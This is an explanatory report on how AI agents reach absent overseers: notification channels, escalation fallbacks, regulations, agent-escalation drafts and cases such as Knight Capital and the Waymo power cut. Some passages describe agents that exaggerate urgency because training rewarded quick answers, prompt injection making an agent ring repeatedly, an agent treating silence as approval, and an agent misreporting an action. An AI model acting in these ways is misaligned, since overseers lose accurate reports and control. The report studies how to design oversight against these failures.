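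The sender can set an expiry time, but Apple doesn't guarantee that it will take effect. A request that expires at 3.20 could appear at 3.40, after the agent has paused the import and kept the table. The message should therefore include the deadline, and the agent's software should refuse a late approval.

On Android, the main choice is between normal and high priority. According to Firebase's *Set and manage Android message priority*, normal messages may wait if the phone is in Doze, a battery-saving state that it can enter when the screen is off, as it could well be on a meeting-room table. High-priority messages can wake the phone. But if an app's high-priority messages over the previous seven days didn't lead to visible notifications, Google may downgrade new ones. It also downgrades messages to people who have turned off the app's notifications.

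Google's Firebase service stores messages for an offline phone for up to 28 days. It holds at most 100 per app, not counting messages that newer ones can replace, and if more arrive, it discards all of those messages. An agent that reports every small step could exceed that limit while the developer's phone is off, and its question would be lost with the reports. Google suggests letting each new message replace the last. This suits progress reports, but a question needs a separate label so that a progress report doesn't replace it. The app can also fetch anything it missed from the agent's server when it next opens.

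Firebase estimates that apps that don't keep their list of phones up to date are likely to lose 15 per cent of messages to inactive devices. Many of these messages go to phones nobody uses any more, so the figure doesn't mean that 15 per cent of requests to phones in daily use are lost. But someone who has just replaced a phone can miss requests if the agent is still sending them to the old one.

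### How focus modes change delivery

On an iPhone, the app that sends a notification gives it one of four interruption levels. Apple describes how they behave:

| Level | Lights up the screen | Overrides scheduled delivery | Breaks through a Focus | Overrides the silent switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | No | No | No | No |
| Active | Yes | No | No | No |
| Time Sensitive | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
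| Critical | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The scheduled delivery setting saves up notifications and shows them at chosen times. The second column describes a phone where neither scheduled delivery nor a Focus is holding the notification back.

A question about a disk that will fill up in half an hour fits the Time Sensitive notification level, which Apple intends for things like account security problems and package deliveries. But the user can turn off Time Sensitive interruptions, as Apple's *UNNotificationInterruptionLevel.timeSensitive* explains, and the silent switch still mutes the sound. Someone asleep beside a silenced phone probably won't notice the screen light up.

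A critical alert makes a sound even on a silenced phone. Apple has to approve each app that sends them, and it says they are extremely rare and typically come from public agencies or apps that help people manage their health or home. An agent that watches a house for burst pipes might qualify, but a coding agent probably wouldn't, even if its question concerned $5,000 of lost sales. The coding agent's designer therefore can't rely on critical alerts to wake anyone.

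### Ninety-seven emails at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a trading firm that handled about 10 per cent of all trading in US-listed shares. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the SEC, the US financial regulator, describes how a technician missed one of the firm's eight servers when installing new trading software. That server still held Power Peg, a program Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new software reused the setting that switched Power Peg on.

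At about 8.01 a.m. on 1 August 2012, a Knight system began emailing a group of staff about an error labelled "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 of these messages before the market opened at 9.30, and nobody acted on them. After the opening, one of Knight's servers kept sending orders for trades it had already completed. It made more than four million trades in about 45 minutes, and Knight ultimately lost over $460 million.

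The emails went out in real time, so a delivery report would have shown no problem. But Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff didn't generally review such messages when they arrived. The firm had nearly an hour and a half to find the fault before the market opened but didn't use that time, and it didn't use the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened either.

It's less clear that reading the messages would have prevented the loss. The SEC calls them a "potential opportunity". "Power Peg disabled" sounds reassuring unless the reader knows that no server should have been running Power Peg. Knight's main risk-monitoring tool also relied on what the viewer already knew. Senior staff saw huge holdings build up in one account on its screen, but the tool produced no automatic alerts and didn't show the account's limit.

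### The backup warnings GitLab never received

GitLab runs a website where programmers store and discuss code. On the night of 31 January 2017, an engineer trying to repair a secondary database accidentally ran a delete command on the main one and stopped it after it had removed about 300 GB. The team then looked for the daily backups and found none. GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017) explains that the backup program was the wrong version for the database and had been stopping with an error.

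The failed backups generated warning emails, but the receiving server rejected them because they lacked the authentication that GitLab's mail system required. The backup process had no other way to report a problem, and nobody was responsible for testing the backups.

GitLab restored the site from a copy that an engineer had happened to make about six hours before the accident. The site was down for around 18 hours, and GitLab lost changes to roughly 5,000 projects. A working daily backup could have been up to a day old, so knowing that the backups were failing might have shortened the recovery more than it reduced the data loss.

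GitLab's staff could not tell from an empty inbox whether the backups were working or the warnings were failing. Software can remove this ambiguity by sending a regular message when all is well and raising an alarm when one doesn't arrive. GitLab took a step in this direction with a public dashboard showing the age of the latest backup. During a long task, an agent could check in every half hour, and a program on another machine could alert the overseer if a check-in is late. The routine check-ins should not go to the overseer's phone, where they would add to alert fatigue.

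Neither Knight's system nor GitLab's backup process waited for an acknowledgement. A ten-minute timeout would have detected the lack of response in either case, but the system would still have needed another way to reach someone.

### Why a second channel helps less than expected

The obvious remedy is to send an urgent request through two channels. If each fails 10 per cent of the time and the failures are independent, both fail together only 1 per cent of the time. But some problems, such as a dead phone battery, can disable both channels at once. Reliability engineers often estimate the effect with the beta-factor model:

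$$P(\text{all fail}) \approx \beta p + \big[(1-\beta)\,p\big]^n$$

Here $p$ is the chance that any one channel fails, $n$ is the number of channels, and $\beta$ is the share of failures that affect all of them. If each channel fails 10 per cent of the time and 30 per cent of those failures are shared, two channels fail together about 0.03 + 0.07² = 3.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent if failures were independent.

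| Channels | No shared failures | 10% shared | 30% shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Two | 1.0% | 1.8% | 3.5% |
| Three | 0.1% | 1.1% | 3.0% |

If 30 per cent of failures are shared, adding a third channel lowers the overall failure rate by only half a percentage point, because shared causes alone produce a failure rate of 3 per cent. Choosing two channels that share fewer causes of failure works better than adding a third of the same kind.

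The choice depends on what the channels share:

| Channel added to a phone notification | What can still stop both |
|---|---|
| Chat message on the same phone | A flat battery, lost signal, a Focus, or a fault in Apple's or Google's delivery service |
| Text message to the same phone | A flat battery, or a phone in another room |
| Email to a laptop | An overseer who is asleep, driving or away from all screens |
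| Call to a landline in the same house | An overseer who is out, or a fault in the agent's own computer |

Apps that look unrelated may depend on the same company to send their notifications. OneSignal, which sends push notifications for other companies' apps, once reported that about 3 per cent of its notifications to Apple devices were failing after a slight change in how Apple's connections worked. A request sent through two apps that used OneSignal could have failed in both for the same reason.

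An emergency can also disable the channel that is supposed to report it. If the coding agent sends its messages through the server whose disk is filling up, the full disk may stop the warning as well as the customers' payments. During GitLab's outage, its public monitoring site could not handle the number of visitors. GitLab's internal monitoring kept working, and staff wrote their announcement on a separate private copy of GitLab.

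The shared cause of failure that is hardest to remove is the person being unavailable. Someone under anaesthetic won't answer a call, a text or an email, however independent the networks are, so only a request to someone else can get around this.

A designer can estimate $\beta$ by sending harmless test requests through both channels and counting how often both go unanswered. The tests should cover nights, meetings and travel, because testing only during office hours would miss most of the shared failures.

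### How agent products reach people who are away

By late 2026, several coding agents could send questions to a phone. Claude Code does this through Remote Control, which connects a session on the user's computer to the Claude phone app. Anthropic's guide describes two settings. "Push when actions required" covers permission prompts and questions, while "Push when Claude decides" lets the agent choose when to send a notification. There are no separate settings for particular kinds of event, but a user can ask in the prompt to be notified when, for example, the tests finish.

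The user can answer from the phone, and permission prompts stay open until someone answers. Some other dialogs close after five minutes by default, and Claude Code then continues as if the user had chosen to do nothing. The computer has to stay on and connected. In one mode, a network outage of about ten minutes makes the Remote Control program exit, and someone has to restart it. If a browser or desktop app showing the session loses contact with the computer, it displays a message such as "Remote Control disconnected", which doesn't show whether the agent is still working. According to the guide, an iPhone's Focus or Android's battery saving can also delay notifications.

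Remote Control isn't available to organisations that use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services, or to those with Anthropic's strictest data-retention or health-privacy settings. Their overseers need another channel, and some of these organisations probably handle the data that agents could harm most.

OpenAI added its coding agent, Codex, to the ChatGPT phone app in May 2026. In one example from OpenAI's *Work with Codex from anywhere* (2026), Codex reaches a choice between two designs while the user is commuting, and the user picks one on their phone. MacRumors' *OpenAI Brings Codex Remote Access to ChatGPT Mobile App* (2026) reports that users get a notification when Codex finishes or needs input.

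Some users found that requests still didn't reach them. In *Codex approval requests should trigger mobile push notifications*, a post on OpenAI's forum, HanakoAbsed complains that approval requests are "too easy to miss" because the button is small and low on the screen and there is no clear sign that the task has stopped. Users might therefore think Codex is still working. A member of OpenAI's staff called the suggestions practical and passed them on, and another user replied that the team had apparently confirmed the feature. A second user, in *Push Notifications for Permission Requests During Remote Sessions*, describes sessions that can stall because nothing alerts the phone. A third, in *Codex on the chatgpt mobile app gives notifications pings*, had turned notifications on and still received none.

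These complaints are individual reports of stalled work. There seems to be no well-documented public case from 2025 or 2026 in which an agent sent a warning, nobody read it, and serious harm followed. Such cases may be rare, since an unread blocking request usually only delays the work. They may also be hard to identify, because investigators would need a record of what the overseer saw as well as what the agent sent.

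GitHub's phone app shows how designers can overlook the moment when an agent needs help. In February, GitHub (2026) introduced live notifications for agents working on proposed code changes, with four states: in progress, completed, failed and cancelled. None of these described an agent waiting for an answer. In July, GitHub extended the feature to remote sessions of Copilot CLI, its command-line agent, and included alerts for when the agent needs input.

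Business software often puts requests in a shared queue. In products from UiPath, which makes office automation software, an agent's escalation becomes a task in an application called Action Center. UiPath's *Escalations* explains that a company can assign every task to one person, share tasks among a group, or let a language model choose the recipient. If the model can't find a valid recipient, the software leaves the task unassigned. This avoids showing it to the wrong person, but the request then waits until somebody looks through the queue. UiPath recommends a fixed recipient when a company needs guaranteed routing. Even then, the task is only guaranteed to appear on that person's list, and they may be on holiday.

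### The costs of reaching people anywhere

Choosing the right channel requires some information about where the person is. Claude Code skips phone notifications while the user is typing in the connected terminal. Users can extend this to any time they are at the computer by having another program create a file when the screen unlocks and delete it when the screen locks. The file reveals very little about the user, but it can be wrong. If the user walks to a meeting and the screen takes ten minutes to lock, Claude Code will skip any phone notification it would have sent in that time.

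Calendars, location and sleep data would help an agent better guess which channel a person is using. They would also give whoever runs the software a detailed record of the person's life, and an employer could use it to check who was at their desk. A status the person sets by hand, such as "phone only until 3", reveals less and may be more accurate, provided they remember to change it.

Remote approval also puts work information on personal devices. While Remote Control is connected, Anthropic stores a transcript of the session on its servers to keep the user's devices in sync. HanakoAbsed wants notifications to identify the action that needs approval, which would help overseers decide whether to interrupt what they are doing. But this could also reveal a customer's name on a locked phone in public. A notification can show only the type of action and the deadline until the person unlocks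 the phone.

Attackers can exploit any route that an overseer uses to approve an action. Someone with a stolen phone or password might approve a dangerous command, and a fake request might persuade the overseer to reveal a password. In the Apple forum thread, the developer was reluctant to post the codes that identify users' phones in case someone used them to send unauthorised notifications. Claude Code's Trusted Devices setting reduces the risk of someone using a stolen phone or password to approve commands. It accepts Remote Control commands only from devices the user has enrolled, and it asks for a fingerprint, face scan or similar check if the last sign-in is more than 18 hours old. The setting is still in beta and off by default. When it is on, an overseer who has left their phone at home can't simply answer from a colleague's computer.

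A fake request is harder to stop, because an overseer who expects questions from an agent has a reason to trust a fake one. It helps if notifications never contain a link to a login page or ask for a password, and if overseers always answer inside the app.

Finally, an agent that can ring someone's phone can take up their attention even when nothing is wrong. Suppose ringing raises the overseer's chance of noticing a request in time from 70 to 90 per cent, and the overseer then decides correctly 80 per cent of the time. If a missed request costs $5,000 in lost sales, ringing is worth 0.2 × 0.8 × $5,000 = $800. If it costs only $200 in stalled work, ringing is worth $32. If being woken at night is as bad for the overseer as losing $100, the agent should ring in the first case and wait until morning in the second.

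The agent may misjudge how urgent its request is. If its training rewarded it for getting quick answers, it may learn to describe everything as urgent, and hostile instructions hidden in a web page could make it ring repeatedly until someone gives in. Apple doesn't let apps decide for themselves whether to use its loudest alert, and a company can restrict its agents in the same way. The agent would report the facts, such as when the disk will be full, and a fixed rule would determine whether it rings. Limiting each agent to, say, two calls a night would cap the damage if the rule or the facts were wrong. Alarms about harm already under way could have a separate allowance, so that two needless calls at midnight don't block a real one at four.

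## What the system does when nobody answers

An agent may call and text the developer and still get no reply. What happens next depends on the fallback that a designer or overseer set in advance.

### The possible fallbacks

Seven fallbacks cover most cases:

| Fallback | Suitable when | Dangerous when |
|---|---|---|
| Keep waiting | Nothing gets worse in the meantime | A deadline passes, or the agent has stopped halfway through a job |
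| Ask again | The message may have got lost | Repeated messages wear the overseer down |
| Ask someone else | Another person has the authority and the knowledge | The second person approves without understanding the task |
| Do other harmless work | The other work doesn't depend on the answer | The agent builds on a guess about what the answer will be |
| Move to a safe state | The software can reach a condition in which harm stops growing | The supposedly safe state blocks or endangers other people |
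| End the task | Someone can easily start it again | Ending it loses work or leaves a change half made |
| Proceed | The action is minor and easy to undo | The action is irreversible, or someone could block the overseer's messages |

Waiting for an answer can be expensive, even though it seems cautious. Suppose an agent asks whether to delete the invoices table from a database server whose disk will be full in half an hour, and nobody answers. Doing nothing would lead to $5,000 of lost sales. Deleting the table would postpone the problem, but with a 20 per cent chance of destroying records worth $50,000, its expected cost is $10,000. Pausing the import of marketing data would make a report late, which costs perhaps $200, and the developer could restart the import at any time. The best fallback is therefore to pause the import, even though the agent's question was about deleting the table.

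Stopping can also do harm by leaving a job half finished. If an agent stops after moving half of a company's customer records to a new database, staff may update the wrong copy of a record. The agent should ask its questions before it starts a job that it can't safely leave unfinished. Some systems have no safe way to stop at all, such as an aircraft in flight, which has to keep flying until it can land.

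An agent can reasonably proceed without an answer when the choice is minor, such as between two page layouts, if it records which one it picked. If it does the same for a serious decision, it treats silence as approval. An overseer who wants to refuse then has to do so before the time runs out, and an attacker who wants the action to go ahead only has to stop the agent's message from reaching the overseer.

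### A legal model from automated driving

Car makers already have to build a timed fallback into some automated cars. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a car and control its speed on motorways and similar roads, at up to 130 km/h. To win approval for such a system, a manufacturer has to pass tests on a track and on public roads. When the system needs the driver to take over, events follow this order:

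| Time since the request | What the car does |
|---|---|
| 0 seconds | It asks the driver to take over, suspends films or games on its built-in displays, and keeps driving |
| 4 seconds at the latest | It makes the request more insistent |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | If the driver has not taken over, it starts a minimum-risk manoeuvre |
| After it has stopped | It keeps its hazard lights on and moves off only after manual input |

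In the minimum-risk manoeuvre, the car slows down and stops wherever the risk is lowest. That may be the hard shoulder if the car can change lanes by itself, or its own lane if it can't. The driver can still take over during the manoeuvre. After a severe failure, the car may start the manoeuvre immediately, because waiting ten seconds could be more dangerous than stopping.

When the system knows in advance that it will need the driver, for example at a motorway exit, it has to prompt the driver to take over early enough that the car can stop before that point if nobody responds. A car travelling at 130 km/h covers 361 metres if it waits ten seconds for a response. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre, then takes another nine seconds and 163 metres. The prompt therefore has to come at least 524 metres before the exit.

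The same calculation works for a software agent:

$$T_{\text{ask}} \le T_{\text{harm}} - t_{\text{wait}} - t_{\text{fallback}}$$

Here $T_{\text{ask}}$ is when the agent asks, $T_{\text{harm}}$ is when the harm would begin, $t_{\text{wait}}$ is how long the person has to answer, and $t_{\text{fallback}}$ is how long the fallback takes to work. Suppose the disk will be full at 3.30 pm, pausing the import takes up to ten minutes to have an effect, and the developer should get 15 minutes to answer. The agent then has to ask by 3.05 pm.

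The regulation also requires the car to check that the driver is available before it needs them. The car must have detected at least two signs of this, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and if the warning lasts 15 seconds, it asks them to take over. It also asks them to take over if they leave the seat for more than a second. An agent can't watch its overseer's eyes, but it could ask "Will you be reachable for the next half hour?" before it starts to move a live database, and postpone the move if nobody replies.

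Ten seconds is a reasonable wait for a driver who is already in the seat, although some drivers in Eriksson and Stanton's experiment took more than 25 seconds to resume control. It would be far too short for a developer in a meeting, so the regulation's order of events applies to software better than its numbers do.

Regulation 157 assumes that the car has a driver. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The new regulation requires manufacturers to show that their systems pose no unreasonable risk and, as UN News (2026) reports, to monitor how the vehicles perform once they are on the road.

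### The Human Escalation Mechanism

No equivalent rule exists for software agents, but there are proposals. The most detailed is Sato's Human Escalation Mechanism, which also contains the readiness score. It is an individual Internet-Draft dated 5 September 2026 that expires in March 2027, and no standards body has adopted it.

In this design, the software around the agent enforces the rules, so the agent can't opt out. An escalation goes through five steps:

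1. **Freeze.** The session enters a pending state, in which the software rejects every change the agent tries to make. The agent can still read information and plan.
2. **Notify.** The software contacts the first person on an ordered list. If the message fails to arrive, it moves on to the next person immediately.
3. **Wait.** Each person gets a set time to decide, which must be at least 60 seconds.
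4. **Move on.** When that time runs out, the software normally has 30 seconds to notify the next person.
5. **Fall back.** If nobody on the list decides in time, the software suspends the work until a person sorts it out. An organisation can choose to end the session instead, but suspension is the default.

Suppose the list names the developer, a database administrator and the head of engineering, and each of them has five minutes to answer. If the agent asks at 3.00 pm and nobody answers, the software suspends the work by 3.16 pm. Each person can also ask once for more time, up to their original allowance. If all three do so and then fail to decide, the software might not suspend the work until 3.31 pm, a minute after the disk is full. An organisation therefore has to check both each person's allowance and the longest possible total delay against the time window.

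A list of contacts can make a timely response much more likely. By the earlier estimate for phone messages, one person has a 63 per cent chance of seeing a message within 15 minutes. If three people get five minutes each, the chance that at least one sees it during their turn is about 85 per cent. This assumes their absences are independent, which is unlikely at 3 a.m. if they all live in the same city. The draft accepts a decision from anyone on the list while the request is open, so a developer who sees it late can apparently still answer.

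Organisations can also set the software to approve an action automatically if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. The draft allows this only if the action still passes the organisation's access rules, those rules weren't the reason the request went to a person, and the organisation hasn't classed that type of action as high-value. Before any work begins, the software must reject any configuration that breaks the last condition. That condition is a sensible safeguard, but it depends on the organisation's list. If nobody classed the deletion of old tables as high-value, it won't protect last year's invoices.

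The freeze guarantees that the agent changes nothing while people are deciding, but this can be a weakness when something else is causing the harm. Under the draft, an agent waiting for an answer about the invoices table couldn't pause the marketing import, because that is also a change. A person could tell the agent to pause the import instead, but if nobody answers, the disk fills up unless the company has a separate program to pause the import. Under Regulation 157, by contrast, the car keeps driving while it waits and then brings itself to a stop.

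Parts of the draft are unfinished. Version 05 had only a placeholder for the timeout rules, but version 06 restored them. Sato also leaves it to a later document to define the obligations of people on the contact list who don't respond.

### Confirmation protocols and on-call rotas

*CHEQ* (Rosenberg, White and Jennings, 2025) puts the confirmation step in the service that would carry out the action. If an agent tries to book a flight, for example, the airline's server recognises that the request comes from an agent, holds the booking and sends back a link to a confirmation page. The user logs in and sees the flight, date and price as the airline recorded them, so the agent can't misreport what it is about to buy. Meanwhile, the agent keeps checking another address for the result.

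In the CHEQ draft, the airline's server decides which actions need confirmation, under rules that the user or the airline has set. This is an advantage because the server will hold the booking even if the software around the agent is faulty. Sato instead describes CHEQ as a confirmation that the agent chooses to request.

CHEQ has no rule for what the agent does when nobody answers. It includes no deadline, no second contact and no point at which the agent should stop checking for a result. Its technical sections contain little more than a note that the details are still "to be filled in". The draft by Rosenberg and colleagues expired in April 2026. Sato suggests that CHEQ could deliver requests for the Human Escalation Mechanism, which would supply the deadlines and contacts that CHEQ lacks.

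*Counter-sign* (Kumaresan, 2026), another Internet-Draft, requires every request to state its own deadline and default outcome. In one example, an agent asks to release a payment to a supplier, and the financial controller has 600 seconds to respond. Nobody responds, so the software records a signed rejection and the payment is not made. An auditor can later tell that the request timed out and was not refused by a person. The agent signs the request that contains the deadline and default, and the draft leaves the choice of policy to other software, so an organisation would need a rule to stop an agent from writing "approve after one second".

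Companies that run websites have handled unanswered alarms for years with on-call rotas. Engineers take turns to be reachable, often for a week at a time. When an alarm goes off, paging software rings the engineer on duty, and if nobody acknowledges the alarm within a few minutes, it rings a backup and then perhaps a manager. Unlike someone who is merely on a contact list, an engineer on call has agreed to keep a phone switched on and stay near a computer. A 40-hour working week covers only 24 per cent of the week, so a list of people who are reachable only at work will fail most of the time.

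An on-call engineer may still be the wrong person to answer an agent. They know how to free up disk space but may not know whether the accountants need the invoices, and they may lack the authority to delete another team's data. A company can let the engineer choose a reversible option, such as pausing the import, and leave the permanent decision to the table's owner.

### When many agents ask at once

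Contact lists and rotas work only if the people on them aren't already busy with other requests. Suppose a company runs 40 agents, and each asks a question twice an hour that takes a person 90 seconds to answer. That makes 80 questions and two hours of work every hour, enough to keep two people busy full time even without a backlog.

The queue adds a delay because questions arrive at uneven intervals. A standard queueing model gives the average wait before a person starts on a question. It assumes that questions arrive at random, answer times vary around 90 seconds, and each agent stops work until it gets its answer.

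| People answering | Two questions per agent per working hour | Ten questions per agent per working hour |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.7 minutes | 22.5 minutes |
| Three | 25 seconds | 12.5 minutes |
| Four | 5 seconds | 7.5 minutes |

Judging by the left-hand column, three people seem to be plenty. The right-hand column shows what might happen if a cloud service broke down and all 40 agents ran into trouble together. With two people answering, about 30 agents would be in the queue at any moment. The queue would stop growing only because waiting agents can't ask anything else.

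An ordered contact list can make such a surge worse. If each person has five minutes to answer but the queue is 20 minutes long, most requests will move to the next person before the first has read them, because the software treats a busy person as absent. It would be better to start the five minutes when a request reaches the front of the queue, provided that the total delay still fits within the time window.

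If a single fault caused all the questions, one answer may be enough. An overseer who learns that the cloud service is down can tell all 40 agents to pause instead of answering each request separately.

A surge can also be deliberate. Sato warns that an attacker who can trigger escalations can halt an organisation's work, because each escalation blocks changes until someone responds. The draft therefore limits how often a single agent session can escalate. In a real emergency, that limit could hold back important requests, so the software should at least tell a person when an agent reaches it.

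### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis there, designed its cars to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns to cross. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car sometimes also asks a remote worker to confirm that it can go. Waymo introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked during smaller power cuts.

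In a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates passenger services, Waymo (2026) describes how the checks failed to keep up. A car that asks for confirmation waits until someone answers, which usually happens quickly. Some traffic lights failed as early as noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 pm, the number of requests rose well above normal and answers slowed. Some cars waited at junctions where the lights were out, which added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5.55 pm.

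Waymo says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They logged 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that met the regulator's definition of a car unable to continue without outside help. Over 96 per cent of these stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the car manually in the rest. Some stops came from heavy traffic or other drivers' behaviour rather than dark traffic lights, so the total doesn't show how many were due to unanswered requests.

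The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) reports that at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the electrical substation that had caused the power cut. It also says that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this seems to confuse stops with cars, since only 829 cars were in the area.

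Standing still is normally a safe fallback for one car that is unsure about a junction, but it became unsafe when many cars did it at once on streets that ambulances needed. The cars' requests for help also had a common cause, so the normal rate of requests was a poor guide to how many people Waymo needed to answer them.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that in February 2026, about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. These workers don't watch the cars continuously and only respond to requests. Whether 70 is enough depends on how often the cars ask for help, which outsiders don't know. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven self-driving companies, including Waymo, answered questions from US senator Ed Markey, but none disclosed how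 often remote workers step in.

More staff might not have been enough. A post by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause far longer delays than a staff shortage alone would. Some of the stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which workers freed them mattered. If a queue treats each car separately, workers can spend time on a car that another one is still blocking.

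Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights, and it told the city that it had created a system for deciding which problems to handle first. It can also mark a whole region as having no power, which gives every car there the relevant information and reduces requests. This works like the single answer to 40 agents, since a person establishes the common cause once.

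Waymo also wants its cars to cross dark junctions "more decisively", which means with fewer human checks. This is reasonable if the checks rarely changed what the cars did. But Waymo doesn't state in its accounts how often a remote worker told a car not to go, so outsiders can't judge how much protection the cars lose.

### The pressure to remove the wait

Keeping software agents ready to continue while they wait costs money. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examines records from agent services in everyday use, including 178,799 sessions from a single day. Sessions often sat idle for minutes to hours between steps, keeping their conversation history, files and other working data so that they could continue where they had left off. In tests of ten applications, including the coding agents Codex and Claude Code, a single session's isolated workspace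 used up to 28 GB of memory.

The idle time includes time users spent reading a result, thinking about what to ask next or having lunch, so it doesn't measure unanswered requests for approval alone. But an agent waiting for approval takes up memory in the same way, and its user is waiting for the work. The company that runs the agent and the user therefore both have a reason to shorten the wait by closing idle sessions, having the agent ask fewer questions or letting it proceed without an answer.

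When an agent proceeds without an answer, the savings are easier to see than the losses. Suppose each wait costs $15 in delayed work and computing, and each action has a 2 per cent chance of causing a $5,000 loss that the overseer would have prevented. Over 100 requests, proceeding without an answer saves $1,500 and causes an average of $10,000 in losses. But a team that lets its agent proceed has a 55 per cent chance of seeing no accident in the first 30 requests, and may conclude that the questions were pointless.

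Reducing the cost of waiting relieves some of this pressure, but designers must still decide what the system does when nobody answers. Chang and colleagues argue that software should distinguish finished sessions from those that are waiting. When they moved waiting sessions' data out of memory, memory use fell by a factor of 4.6. An agent could then wait overnight for an answer at little cost to the company that runs it.

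A long wait also creates a risk that the situation will change before the answer comes. If the agent checks the invoices table at 6 p.m. and the developer approves its deletion at 9 a.m. the next day, an accountant may have started using the table in between. The agent should repeat its checks before it deletes anything, and ask again if the results have changed.

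## Which oversight guarantees survive an unreachable overseer

A company that describes its agents as working under human oversight may be promising any of three things:

- **Approval:** no action on an agreed list, such as deleting a production database table, happens unless a person has approved it.
- **Rescue:** if harm is already under way, a person will stop it.
- **Notice:** if something goes wrong, a person will know about it by a set time, such as within an hour.

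Customers may hear all three as the same promise, but only the approval promise can hold while nobody is answering.

### Safety and liveness

The distinction computer scientists draw between safety and liveness properties explains why. A safety property means that something bad never happens, and a liveness property means that something good eventually happens. Leslie Lamport introduced the two terms in 1977. At a road junction, "the lights are never green in both directions" is a safety property, and "every waiting car eventually gets a green light" is a liveness property. Lights stuck on red in every direction satisfy the safety property but violate the liveness property, because no car ever gets through.

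As Bowen Alpern and Fred Schneider defined it in 1985, a safety property is violated at an identifiable point, and nothing later can repair the violation. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, so it can't fail at any particular moment, because the good thing may still happen.

The three promises look like this in symbols:

$$\text{Approval:}\quad \text{do}(a,t) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' < t:\ \text{approve}(a,t')$$

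$$\text{Rescue:}\quad \text{harm}(t) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' \le t+d:\ \text{stop}(t')$$

$$\text{Notice:}\quad \text{problem}(t) \Rightarrow \exists\, t' \le t+d:\ \text{know}(t')$$

The first line means that if the agent takes action $a$ at time $t$, a person approved it at an earlier time $t'$. The other two mean that a person stops the harm, or knows of the problem, within $d$ minutes of its start. The approval promise concerns the past, so software can check it before letting the agent act. Rescue and notice depend on a person's future actions, which software can request but can't bring about.

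Strictly speaking, the deadline $d$ makes rescue and notice safety properties too, because missing it is a definite breach. They would be liveness properties if they promised only that a person would act eventually. Like liveness properties, though, they fail if everything stops, while the approval promise still holds.

### A five-hour flight

Suppose the developer leaves an agent working on the company's database and boards a five-hour flight without internet access. Nobody else is on the contact list.

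An hour after take-off, the agent tries to delete the old invoices table. The database blocks any deletion the developer hasn't approved, so the table is still there when the plane lands, and the only harm is a four-hour delay. This guarantee holds whatever the agent does, because the database enforces it. It would fail if the list of actions that need approval covered deletion commands but not deletions inside a script, or if the software treated silence as approval.

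The approval may still be careless. If the developer lands, finds 12 requests and approves them all while queuing to leave the plane, the company loses its invoices even though it has kept its promise. In this one respect, an overseer who can't answer protects the table better than one who answers without reading. Careless approval is a serious weakness, since Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts.

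The agent is also running a script that tidies up customers' addresses. The script only edits records, so it isn't on the list. An hour into the flight, a bug starts giving customers one another's addresses, 100 a minute. By the time the plane lands, 24,000 addresses are wrong, and the rescue promise has failed. A fallback rule that pauses any script after 500 changes would have stopped this one within five minutes. That rule provides a different guarantee, that the harm will stop whether or not a person stops it. Most customers would probably be happy to have this guarantee instead of the rescue promise.

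The company has also promised that somebody will know about any fault affecting customers within an hour. Its software detects the wrong addresses after ten minutes and messages the developer's phone, which is switched off. The company can't keep this promise by improving the software, but it could by having a colleague on the ground receive the message.

Software can enforce a weaker version of the guarantee by pausing the agent once an hour has passed since its overseer last confirmed that they were reachable. This works like the dead man's handle on a train, which applies the brakes when the driver lets go. The company would have to accept that agents stop soon after their overseers fall asleep. Pausing the agent also doesn't help customers whose parcels are already on their way to the wrong houses.

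### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. These are safety components of regulated products and systems for certain listed uses, such as ranking job applicants. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that an agent isn't necessarily high-risk. For example, one that tidies a shop's database probably isn't.

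Under Article 14, providers (the companies that supply high-risk systems) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and press a stop button or use a similar procedure that brings it to "a halt in a safe state". The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context.

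Article 14 doesn't set a response time or require anyone to be within reach of the stop button, so a provider could argue that a working button is enough. The best counterargument is that Article 14 requires people to be able to oversee the system "effectively", which nobody can do from a plane when the agent acts quickly. That reading is reasonable, but the wording doesn't settle the matter. Laws can be much more specific. For example, the UN regulation on automated lane keeping requires checks that the driver is available and sets a minimum waiting time.

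One paragraph of Article 14 does create an approval promise, for systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. The organisation using such a system may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. If two such people aren't available, the organisation has to wait. EU or national law can lift this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

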